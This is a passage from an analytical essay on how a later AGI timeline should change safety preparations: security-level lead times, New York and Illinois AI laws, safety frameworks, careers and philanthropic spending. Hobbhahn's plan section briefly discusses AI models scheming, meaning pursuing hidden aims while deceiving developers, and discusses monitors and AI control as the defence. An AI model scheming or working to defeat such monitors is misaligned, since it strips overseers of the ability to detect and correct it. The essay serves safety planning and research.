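Much of this work is slow. Chipmakers need years to develop security features, so AI companies have to approach them during chip design. The task force behind the SL5 standard therefore devoted its first draft to measures with long lead times. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

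Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, also recommends building the option now and deciding later whether to use it. He thought the United States was years away from being able to protect AI systems from hostile states, even if its security depended on doing so tomorrow. He proposes starting with small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them. In an emergency, these could house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale secure data centres would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars.

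The lead time may also be longer than planned. Thiergart's talk *Security* (2025) gave a target of three years, "ideally shorter", which would have meant mid-2028. The target now extends to 2029.

The evidence on late projects applies more directly to this work than to AGI. A secure data centre is a large construction project with a plan and a target date, like those in the overrun data. A forecaster who moves AGI later because projects run late should also expect her preparations to run late. Suppose she multiplies all her estimates of the time until AGI by 1.6. Her chance that AGI arrives before a three-year security project is finished falls from 26% to 11%. But if the security project also takes 1.6 times as long as planned, the chance returns to 26%.

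She may also be using the wrong milestone. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for a company that is close to fully automating its AI research, which could happen well before AGI. If it does, the chance of being late is higher than she would estimate from her AGI forecast.

### Incident response, evaluators and powers to halt a project

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and she signed the final, amended version in March 2026. The Act will take effect about eighteen months after the legislature first passed it.

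Under the act, AI developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, every quarter according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). The assessments cover risks of killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. California's law took effect only about three months after it was signed, but it gives developers 15 days to report an incident.

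A report is useful only if its recipient can act on it. New York has set up an office to handle the reports, and its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. That is fairly late, since the law takes effect six weeks later. Containing a dangerous model is also a different job from fining a company for a late report, and it requires rehearsals, technical staff and contacts inside the companies.

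Independent evaluation has the same staffing problem. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a research centre at Binghamton University that will test advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks. New York first announced the centre in January 2026, with $55 million in funding. In Illinois, the bill's House sponsor thought that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could already do the audits. If he's right, the main delay in Illinois has been passing the law. If too few people know how to test the most capable models, training more testers could easily take longer than passing the law did.

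Evaluations also have to be frequent enough to keep up with the models. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed in April, it grows eightfold between annual audits and by about 70% between quarterly assessments. Annual audits are a reasonable way to check whether a company keeps its promises, but they are too infrequent to detect new dangers reliably.

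Legal powers to halt a dangerous project are the least developed of these preparations. In September 2026 New York's governor was considering adding "kill switches" to the state's rules. Infobae describes these as emergency mechanisms for isolating or shutting down an advanced model that is out of control. If such a rule took as long to take effect as the RAISE Act, it would start in mid-2028.

Governments can move much faster in an emergency. A commenter on a post about planning for short timelines gave the example of the Patriot Act, which the United States passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But an emergency law can only grant the power to shut a model down. The developer still needs a tested way to do it, including for copies running in other companies' data centres, and legislators can't create one in a week.

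The next table compares these lead times with the chance that AGI arrives first, for someone who starts each preparation today.

| Preparation | Lead time | Invented forecast | Every date × 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on SL5, once everything is built | 6 months | under 1% | under 1% |
| A law like New York's, from signature | 1 year | 2% | under 1% |
| Audits like Illinois's, from signature | 18 months | 7% | 2% |
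| Building the option of SL5 | 3 years | 26% | 11% |
| The same, with a typical nuclear project's 40% overrun | 4.2 years | 41% | 21% |

Lengthening the timeline makes little difference to the first two rows, where the chance of being late was already small. It matters most for the slow projects, but even after the correction, the chance of finishing SL5 too late is between one in nine and one in five.

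### A safety plan that uses present techniques

At the start of 2025, Hobbhahn imagined an AI company telling him that it would build AGI by 2027, follow his safety plan, and accept no more than three months' delay (*What's the short timeline plan?*, 2025). He wanted to have the best possible answer ready. Hobbhahn, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had a median of about 2027 for an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company. His argument doesn't depend on that median, because he thought people with later medians should still give his scenario a chance of, say, more than 10%, and that this was enough to justify having a plan.

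The plan assumes no scientific breakthroughs in safety and no major treaties, only improved versions of existing tools. It has two minimum goals. The first is that by the time an AI can replace a top researcher, the company protects the AI's weights to at least SL4, the second-highest security level. The second is that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research isn't successfully scheming, which means pursuing its own aims while hiding this from its developers.

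For the second goal, Hobbhahn relies mainly on current models writing out much of their reasoning in words people can read. He argues that companies should preserve this readable reasoning, even if doing so doubles the cost of ordinary uses and raises the cost of high-stakes uses up to fivefold. They should then run automatic monitors over the reasoning and actions of every important model. If the readable reasoning disappears, the main defence becomes AI control, which means designing safeguards that work even if the model is trying to defeat them.

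Hobbhahn gives no lead times for these techniques, but some look short. Simple probes that read a model's internal activity take almost no compute to run, and thousands could run at once. He thought nobody had tried very hard to make them work in practice. But building tests of whether a monitor works would take at least as much effort as inventing the monitor.

Security was the weak point. He thought companies probably couldn't implement all the SL5 recommendations within two or three years, so they would have to choose the most important ones. He also worried that a company wouldn't see the need for some of them until it was too late to build them.

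Hobbhahn acknowledges a more basic problem with the plan. A company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to pay double for readable reasoning. The commenter who mentioned the Patriot Act noted that the plan leaves everything to the companies, and suggested a second plan for governments, with emergency preparation and detailed proposals for officials to use if they suddenly became much more worried.

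A forecaster who moves her median from five years to eight has little reason to drop Hobbhahn's plan. Writing it takes a few people a few months, and most of the monitoring would be useful for the AI agents that companies already run. The plan would be worth the effort unless she thought early arrival almost impossible. But the lower chance of early arrival could reasonably change a company's mind about paying five times as much for readable reasoning.

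### Open Philanthropy's 10% in 2016

In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy decided to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Its reasoning relied on the chance that such AI would arrive within a stated period and did not use a median estimate.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave transformative AI a "nontrivial likelihood" of arriving within twenty years. He defined transformative AI roughly as AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His estimate was "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness", meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%.

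A 10% chance of arrival within twenty years is compatible with a very late median. If the chance is exactly 10%, and arrival is equally likely in each year that it hasn't already happened, the median is about 130 years away. Karnofsky thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away.

Karnofsky wrote that without the 10% figure, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, though not such a high priority. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the stakes in AI were so much higher than in the organisation's work on American policy that they more than made up for the AI work having only a 10% chance of being relevant.

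He chose twenty years because philanthropy often supports people and organisations for many years before they achieve much, so he considered an event twenty years away to be urgent. A funder who could get results in six months would not have needed to look so far ahead.

The 10% figure had a fairly thin basis. Karnofsky found expert surveys and trend extrapolations unhelpful, and relied more on long conversations with three technical advisers, one of whom was Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. He warned that all three were early in their careers and didn't represent the field. He had almost no evidence for an accurate median, but the decision needed only a rough lower bound. His view that a thorough investigation would probably not put the chance below 10% was enough for that.

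### Commitments triggered by capability

A company can tie a precaution to a measurement instead of a date, so nobody has to agree about timelines first. Many AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for dangerous capabilities and what they will do if they find them. For example, a company might commit to protecting a model's weights to a certain level once the model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. If that capability arrives ten years later than expected, the company takes the precaution ten years later.

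The precaution that a trigger sets off also has to be strong enough. When Nevo wrote his proposal, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that substantially helped people cause mass casualties. SL2 keeps out professional opportunists but not organised cybercriminals or insiders. In OpenAI's framework, he found no concrete security commitments for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

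During 2026 these frameworks started to become legal requirements. California's law, in force since January, requires large developers to publish one. New York's will do the same from 2027 and Illinois's from 2028. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to satisfy all three states, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill. Companies still write their own frameworks, so they can obey the law with a trigger that is too high or a precaution that is too weak.

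In September 2026 OpenAI also called for safety cases before frontier training continues. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It requires a developer to have evidence of safety before continuing, whereas an ordinary trigger lets the developer continue until a test reveals a danger. This makes a safety case stricter when the tests are unreliable. But if the research needed to produce this evidence starts only when a company wants to begin training, the company will face a long wait or a strong temptation to accept a weak case.

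Any measure behind a trigger needs lead time. If it takes L months to put in place, and the capability that the company is measuring doubles every T months, the trigger has to sit below the dangerous level by a factor of

2^(L/T)

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months and 512 in three years. Suppose the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. A company can then wait to start a six-month precaution until AI can do tasks of about 700 hours. It would have to start a three-year precaution when AI can do tasks of about four hours, and no company will begin construction on that evidence.

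The SL5 task force addresses this by dividing the work in two. Companies would do the slow part in advance and leave only the last six months of work for after the trigger. Starting that last part requires no forecast, but someone still has to decide when to start the slow part, and that decision depends on the chance of early arrival as much as it would without a trigger.

The arithmetic also assumes that progress stays steady and that the tests detect it. If the doubling time fell to two months, the trigger for the six-month precaution would need to be a factor of 8 below the dangerous level instead of 2.8. A company that tests its models only every few months should leave an even bigger margin.

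### The case for waiting

Rules adopted early can do more harm than they prevent. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits required by the Illinois law an "expensive requirement" for firms with few lawyers or none. This isn't a very convincing criticism of the law, since the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab thought many of the requirements were modest for such a powerful technology. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will have to obey the law, both supported it.

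The technology trade group TechNet had a better objection: private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety because there were no national standards or certifications. An auditor without a standard might approve almost anything, and the public would trust a certificate that meant very little. If the extra year before 2028 goes into writing good standards, it could be worth the small risk that the invented forecaster assigns to it, but it would be much harder to justify on the AI Futures Project's numbers.

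Rules written today may also be a poor fit for later systems. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that now, but according to Mondaq, analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then the rules may cover many harmless models. They could also miss a dangerous one if researchers learn to train it with less computing power.

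Karnofsky once gave a lot of weight to a similar objection, that AI would work so differently by the time transformative AI arrived that safety research done in 2016 would probably be irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because he came to see a real chance of transformative AI within twenty years, and the objection is much weaker if it arrives soon.

Laws that fit today's AI systems are also most likely to work if AGI arrives early, when there would be no time to write new ones. Ord, in his Forethought essay, expects a world in which transformative AI arrives in 2028 to look broadly like today's, with the same leading companies and main technologies. By 2035 both could be different. If AGI takes longer, legislators can amend a law, as New York did within months of signing its own. But they may not do so, and companies that have built their business around a law will often lobby to keep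 it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case against drastic early measures in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points that could fail. They would rather build resilience, meaning society's ability to cope when things go wrong. Their proposals include transparency rules for developers and more technical expertise in government.

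That argument counts against some of these preparations far more than others. Incident reporting and a well-staffed evaluation centre are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. SL5 conflicts more with their argument because it would tightly restrict access to the most capable models, but building the option doesn't restrict anyone until a company or government uses it. The conflict is greatest over powers to halt a project, because a government could use them too early or to favour one company over another.

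Karnofsky also worried about premature regulation. He thought that raising the profile of AI risk had already led to some inaccurate media coverage, which could encourage bad laws. He favored proceeding carefully because he still thought acting was worth the risk.

The strongest candidates for early action are measures that would be useful whenever AGI arrives. Better security protects companies from thieves today, and regulators learn from incident reports how AI systems fail. Keeping such measures in place for an extra ten years wastes little, because they do some good throughout.

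Planning for short timelines also leaves more room to change course. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that there is time to make a new plan if AGI arrives later than expected, but not if it arrives earlier. He makes an exception for work that nobody can rush at the end, such as building a research community.

A power to halt projects is harder to justify this way, because it does no good until a government needs it and could do harm in the meantime. Legislators could reduce that risk by granting the power early but allowing its use only after a model reaches a measured level of capability. No project would have to stop today, and officials and companies could use the time before that point to work out how to shut a model down safely.

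## Which plans gain when the median moves later?

Slow plans gain most when the median moves later, because a project that pays off after AGI arrives may be too late to matter. If a project pays off in d years, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived by then is

1 − F(d)

The table gives this chance for the invented forecaster, first with her original median of five years and then with two of the corrections that move it to eight.

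| Project pays off after | Original forecast | Stretch only the time beyond year 3 | Every date × 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 87% | 87% | 96% |
| 5 years | 50% | 63% | 72% |
| 8 years | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 19% | 43% | 39% |
| 20 years | 4% | 20% | 13% |

If she stretches only the part of her forecast after year 3, her chance of AGI within three years stays at 26%, so she has no reason to relax her preparations for early arrival. But a ten-year project becomes more than twice as likely to finish before AGI arrives. Multiplying every date by 1.6 instead cuts the three-year chance to 11%, but raises the ten-year project's chance of finishing in time by slightly less.

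The median is a good guide only for projects that would produce results close to it. Under all five of the earlier corrections, an eight-year project has a 50% chance of finishing before AGI arrives, because the median is eight years. The chance ranges from 63% to 87% for a five-year project and from 6% to 21% for a twenty-year project.

Like the secure data centres, these projects may run late. If the five-year project takes eight years, its chance of finishing in time is back to 50% under every correction.

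### Ord's book

When Ord started writing *The Precipice*, his book on the risks to humanity's future, he wasn't sure he should, because he thought AGI might be too close. After it came out, he believed for a while that there was no time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, and he explains why with a short calculation in his essay for Forethought.

Ord allows about five years for a book to have a real impact. The author has to plan it, win a contract, write it and wait for the publisher, and readers then take another year or more to act on it. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if he ignored AI timelines.

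The invented forecaster would keep only 50% of the book's value, or 63% to 72% after the two corrections in the table. A slow project beats one that pays off immediately if it would do more than 1/(1 − F(d)) times as much good. This threshold is 1.25 for Ord's book. For the forecaster's five-year project, it is 2 under the original forecast and about 1.4 to 1.6 after the corrections. For a ten-year project, it falls from 5.2 to about 2.3 to 2.6.

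Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. By that standard, if the invented forecaster's best option is a ten-year project, it would often stop being the best under her original forecast but often remain the best after a correction, so in this case her median should affect her choice.

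In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord allows for a bigger loss of 20% or even 50% for a five-year project, but thinks the project would easily make up for it if it had 10 or 100 times the impact. He also thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AGI made years of their work obsolete, since the decision to do that work could still have been right given what they knew.

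### Doctoral study

A doctorate takes three to seven years, according to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, whose author started one in AI safety and quit. Its value comes from the research that follows, so it depends on how much of that research the forecaster could do before AGI.

Suppose she spends five years on her doctorate and then plans five years of research. Under her original forecast, she can expect to complete about 1.6 years of that research before AGI arrives. With either correction, she can expect about 2.6 or 2.7. If she treated her median as the arrival date, she would expect no years of research before AGI under the original forecast and three under the corrected one, so she would undervalue the doctorate at first and slightly overvalue it later.

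Career advice sometimes treats the median as the arrival date. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* suggests that a doctorate looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much stronger on a ten-year timeframe, which would leave about five years for research. A reader objected that "within ten years" is not the same as "in ten years". If AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, and a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, then it has a 29% chance of arriving before a five-year doctorate ends. The ten years aren't guaranteed, though a student would probably still finish in time.

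The risk is smaller if the student can leave. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that a doctorate doesn't lock anyone in for six years, and that a student who comes to expect AGI sooner can move somewhere with more influence. It also warns that leaving may upset the supervisor and harm the wider safety community. Students do research along the way, so even an unfinished doctorate has some value.

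A later median doesn't remove the other objections to doing a PhD. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that most academic papers never affect anything, that academics lack the computing power and model access for some important work, and that doctorates tend to make people unhappy. But it accepts that the freedom to have ideas and watch them fail is good training in research judgement, which takes years to develop. In the table, the corrections multiply a five-year project's chance of finishing in time by at most 1.4, and the difference between a good supervisor and a bad one could easily matter more.

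### Political careers, fields and institutions

Some plans take so long that a correction changes them from unpromising to plausible. Suppose someone supports a candidate who wins a state office in two years and reaches an influential national post eight years after that. Under the invented forecast, the chance that the politician gets there before AGI is 19%, and the two corrections raise it to about 40%.

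Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists taking junior political offices, outreach to school and university students, and building a community of AI safety researchers in China as examples of plans that are worth more if full automation of AI research comes in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027. The community in China would take a long time to build, and China is more likely to lead in AI if automation comes later, so a later date makes the work both more likely to be ready and more likely to matter.

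Ord gives two examples of how large the benefit can be. In 2009, he and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to effective charities. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

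Ord chose these examples after they had succeeded, and few new organisations or fields grow like that. A planner should multiply the chance of finishing in time by the chance of succeeding at all, and a longer timeline raises only the first.

Long timelines can also change which institutions are worth building. Ord thinks a European AI project would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away. If it were ten years away, he thinks such a project, or an international alternative to one dominant national programme, could be the most important thing to work on.

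### A different political and technical world

A project can finish before AGI and still be useless because the world has changed. Ord asks readers to imagine transformative AI arriving in 2035, nine years after his essay. Nine years before the essay, there were no large language models, and the transformer, the design behind today's models, was about to appear. The next nine years could bring as much technical change.

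He expects politics to change too. By then, American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China might have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. A financial bubble might have burst and ruined today's leading AI companies. AI could have pushed unemployment above 10%, which would make the public far more willing to regulate it.

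None of these events is certain, and Ord doesn't give probabilities for them. But a plan that depends on several features of today's world can fail if any one of them changes. Suppose a ten-year plan needs three things to stay the same, and each has an independent 70% chance of doing so. There is only a 34% chance that all three will, so even if AGI hasn't arrived by then, the plan probably won't suit the new conditions. A training programme for safety researchers depends on much less than a scheme designed around one company's structure or one president's preferences.

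Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to be more open to ideas that couldn't succeed now, and less excited by ideas that rely on the details of the present. They should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs the leading companies or governments. He also thinks they should avoid statements that would discredit them if AGI came late, and spend less time following daily news about which company is ahead.

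All this is good advice for someone founding an institution, but some of it would be bad advice for an official responsible for the next two years, who needs to know which company is ahead.

### Spending an endowment

A foundation that treats AGI as a deadline for spending can do the same calculation with money. If a dollar is useless after AGI, saving it for d years makes sense only if it grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − F(d)). Under the invented forecast, a dollar saved for ten years must grow by 18% a year to make up for the chance that AGI arrives first. After the two corrections, it needs to grow by only 9% or 10% a year, so a later median makes saving look much better.

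But money might still be useful after AGI arrives. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill argues against treating AGI as a hard deadline. He thinks donors should spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. His reasons are that their investments could have grown 10 to 100 times by then, and that they could pay AI systems to do work that organisations now struggle to hire people for. If he is right, a later median means donors wait longer for the best time to give, and the risk that AGI arrives before they give is no longer a reason to hurry.

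MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), written for the funding organisation Manifund, put the figure at 30–50%, partly because other donors with shares in AI companies would become richer too. Someone who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all the money available. If they wait until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and their share would fall to about 1%.

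Manifund also argues that money given now buys experience that takes years to gain. New organisations need that time to find out what works and earn people's trust, and donors need practice before they can give away huge sums well. MacAskill partly agrees, and thinks the best spending will often be the kind that lets a donor give more effectively later. He also worries that his whole argument would fail if expanding philanthropy requires learning from the real world step by step.

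Formal models don't settle how fast funders should spend. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI is likely soon, though its author says the model isn't correct. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also accounts for growth in capital and diminishing returns, and concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. The best rate depends so heavily on what money can buy after AGI that a three-year change in the median could matter little.

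### Could AI finish the work?

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that safety research people couldn't make practical for decades might still be worth doing if AI systems can complete it. Even a hopelessly incomplete line of research could guide what future AI systems work on. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which directions are promising.

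Nesov has in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what it means for something to pursue goals). He contrasts them with research on the inner workings of language models, which might be useful soon without help from future AI. His argument doesn't require a substantial chance of late arrival, so he would keep some of the theoretical research going even if everyone's median were two years away.

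Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, agreed that half a paper on decision theory is probably better than none, but he thought short timelines made such research about ten times less useful. He also doubted that theory was a better use of time than testing present AI systems or working on policy. He added that a mistaken theory could lead future AI systems in the wrong direction, and that theorists have an obvious motive to believe their work will still matter.

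The two positions fit into one formula. If unfinished work keeps a share r of its full value, a project that would take d years keeps

(1 − F(d)) + r × F(d)

Help from AI makes a modest difference to a ten-year project. If r is one tenth, as Charbel-Raphaël's estimate suggests, the project is worth 27% of its full value under the original forecast, instead of 19%. After the corrections, it is worth 45% to 48%, instead of about 40%.

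The chance of handing over unfinished work matters much more for a twenty-year project under the original forecast. It contributes almost 10 percentage points of the project's full value, while finishing in time contributes only 4. The project still keeps only 14% of its full value, so it would have to be about seven times as valuable as an alternative that pays off now. Charbel-Raphaël is right that opportunity cost decides the matter, but a tenfold loss doesn't rule out research that would be twenty times as valuable if completed.

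Somebody also has to decide to run the research. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote *Timelines Forecast* with Lifland, warned under Nesov's post that an AI company's leaders probably won't assign AI researchers to a subject they don't respect. People doing this kind of work should therefore try to make it credible and explain how it would reduce risk. Another commenter thought company leaders hardly mattered, because outside researchers could use publicly available models. Others replied that companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop offering their best models to the public once those became dangerous.

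Another commenter objected that the AI might also be untrustworthy. In that case, the most useful thing to leave behind would be a reliable way to check proposed solutions, so that people could use the AI's help without having to trust it.

### Steps that can't be hurried

Even when AGI will probably arrive late, some long projects have to start now. Suppose a project has three steps that take three years each and must be done in order. If the forecaster multiplies every date by 1.6, the project has a 44% chance of finishing before AGI if it starts immediately and a 35% chance if it starts two years later. The delay reduces the project's expected value by more than a fifth. Under the same forecast, it would reduce a one-year project's expected value by only about a tenth.

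If she could instead divide the work among three times as many people and finish in three years, she could wait six years and still be done by year nine. To decide when to start a project, she therefore needs to know whether money or extra staff could shorten it later, as well as how many years it will take.

Theory can be hard to divide among researchers. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* discusses an idea from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who thinks some problems need one researcher working for years in a row, as Einstein did on general relativity. Ageing research has a different constraint, because scientists have to follow people for years to see how they age. A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argued that collecting this data now would help even if AI later did the analysis.

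AI may shorten some of these steps. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that AI systems might improve their research judgement much faster than people do, and so perhaps reach an answer in fewer steps. But many experiments consist of computations that must run in sequence. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, while shortening each experiment takes technical advances such as faster chips.

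Other steps depend on events in the world. Ord argues in the Wiblin interview that even an extraordinarily intelligent AI might start out like a brilliant graduate with no experience. It might need from six months to twenty years to perform a senior job well, depending on the job, because no number of copies can learn from events that haven't happened yet. The same limit applies to a new institution that has to earn governments' trust by handling several crises well. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) likewise argue in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that people can't always leave the challenges of that period to future AI systems.

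Ord uses the volcano example again. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten or more, the town needs an evacuation plan, because it would have no time to build defences against an early eruption. It should also start on the earthworks that would divert the lava, or it will waste the ten years it may have.

Projects that are mostly programming are better candidates for delay. Jurkovic suggests postponing engineering-heavy research until AI greatly reduces the work involved. A research group could work out its theory and do any slow data collection now, then write the software later.

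## Should early scenarios get more effort than their probability suggests?

Early scenarios should get more effort than their probability suggests if the same effort does more good when AGI arrives early. This is probably true for experienced researchers and officials trying to prevent an AI takeover, less clear for large donors, and possibly false for people trying to improve the future in other ways.

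A planner can give each scenario a weight:

weight = probability × leverage

Leverage is how much good a given effort would do if AGI arrived at a particular time. A later median changes how likely each arrival time is, but not the leverage.

Suppose the invented forecaster thinks effort does three times as much good if AGI arrives within three years as if it arrives later. She gives early arrival a 26% chance, so its weight is 3 × 26 = 78, compared with 74 for later arrival, which is just over half of the total. If she multiplies every time until arrival by 1.6, the chance of early arrival falls to 11%. Its weight is then 3 × 11 = 33, compared with 89 for later arrival, which is 27% of the total.

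| Leverage of early arrival, relative to later | Early share of weight, original forecast | Early share of weight, every date × 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 6% |
| 1 | 26% | 11% |
| 2 | 41% | 20% |
| 3 | 52% | 27% |
| 5 | 64% | 38% |
| 10 | 78% | 55% |

The correction therefore still matters even if early effort has high leverage. To keep giving early arrival half the weight after multiplying her dates, she would have to think that early effort does about eight times as much good. If she stretched only the time beyond year 3, the original column would still apply.

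### Why effort might do more good early

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work on risks that might come early, because more people will work on the later risks and each extra person usually adds less than the one before. He thought people might be underinvesting in scenarios where AI comes soon, even though he considered those scenarios relatively unlikely, because nobody would have time to deal with them later.

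The size of this effect depends on how fast the field grows. The effective altruism movement, which supplies much of AI safety's staff and money, has grown by roughly 10–25% a year. Eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. If every doubling of effort does the same amount of good, one person's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field, so a researcher would do two to six times as much good in a 2027 scenario as in a 2035 one.

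Delaney points out that people can also plan better for AGI built in the near future, because they have a better idea of how companies will build it and which countries will lead. It is much harder to say what anyone should do now about AGI that comes after a long slump and uses a completely different design. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, adds that people tend to think more practically about events that are close in time.

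Delaney's argument about changing course also supports giving early scenarios more effort than their probability suggests, since a planner who prepares for early arrival and turns out to be wrong still has time to switch.

Early arrival may also be more dangerous, since companies and governments would have less time to prepare. Suppose the invented forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it arrives within three years and 5% if it arrives later. Then 58% of her risk of catastrophe comes from the first three years, though she gives AGI only a 26% chance of arriving by then. Delaney suggests that for someone who thinks catastrophe is fairly unlikely, the median catastrophe might come with AGI that arrives around the 20th percentile of their timeline forecast.

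But effort doesn't necessarily reduce risk more where the risk is higher. Delaney also gives the opposite argument, that someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain should expect the few good outcomes to come mostly on long timelines, and might do best to work on making those outcomes more likely.

Both arguments follow from a logistic success curve, which is an S-shaped relation between effort and the chance of success. If the chance of success is q, a small amount of extra effort raises it in proportion to

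q × (1 − q)

If the good done by extra effort is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance of success, effort helps most when q is 50%. An optimist might put the chance of success at 80% if AGI comes early and 95% if it comes late. Effort would then do 3.4 times as much good in the early scenario as in the late one. A pessimist might put the chances at 2% and 20%, and effort would then do about eight times as much good in the late scenario. So the greater risk of short timelines is a reason to put more effort into early scenarios only for people who don't already think success in them is very unlikely.

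### Why effort might do more good late

Many people in AI safety are early in their careers and will have more influence in ten years. Investments can grow, and researchers can train other researchers. But this growth also enlarges the field, which makes each person's early contribution more valuable than a later one of the same size, so a planner has to work out which effect is larger for her. If every doubling of the field's effort does the same amount of good, a donor whose fortune grows as fast as the field has the same leverage early and late, but a researcher who does the same amount of work each year loses leverage as the field grows.

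Delaney notes that someone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to accept AI safety regulation might get more done by assuming a longer timeline.

People would also understand the problem better if AGI came in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027. Researchers would have 8 to 18 more years to make progress in science, philosophy and mathematics, perhaps with help from AI at around today's level. They have studied some of the risks in depth only in the past few years, including the risk that a small group uses AI to seize power.

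### How much is the future worth?

Leverage also depends on how good the future would be without an AI takeover. If it would be twice as good in one scenario as in another, preventing a takeover is worth twice as much in the first. MacAskill and Mia Taylor develop this point in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development, a milestone that could come well before AGI.

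| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | One of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China | The United States and China about equally likely |
| Progress after automation | Very fast, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower than in either earlier scenario |
| The world at the time | Much like today's, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI | A decade's experience of AI at today's level or higher | AI is deeply integrated into the economy and society |

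They divide the benefits of any effort into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and V the value of the future if there is no takeover, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). If an effort changes these to P′ and V′, its total benefit is

(P′ − P) × V + P′ × (V′ − V)

The first term is the benefit of making a takeover less likely. The second is the benefit of making a future without a takeover better, for instance by preventing a coup or improving public debate.

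To estimate V, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed four probabilities for each scenario and multiplied them. They assumed that nearly all of the future's value depends on reaching something close to the best possible outcome, and that any of four failures would probably prevent this. Each probability in the next table assumes no AI takeover and none of the failures in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
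|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people control almost everything) | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures to reflect on values or to reconcile different ones | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
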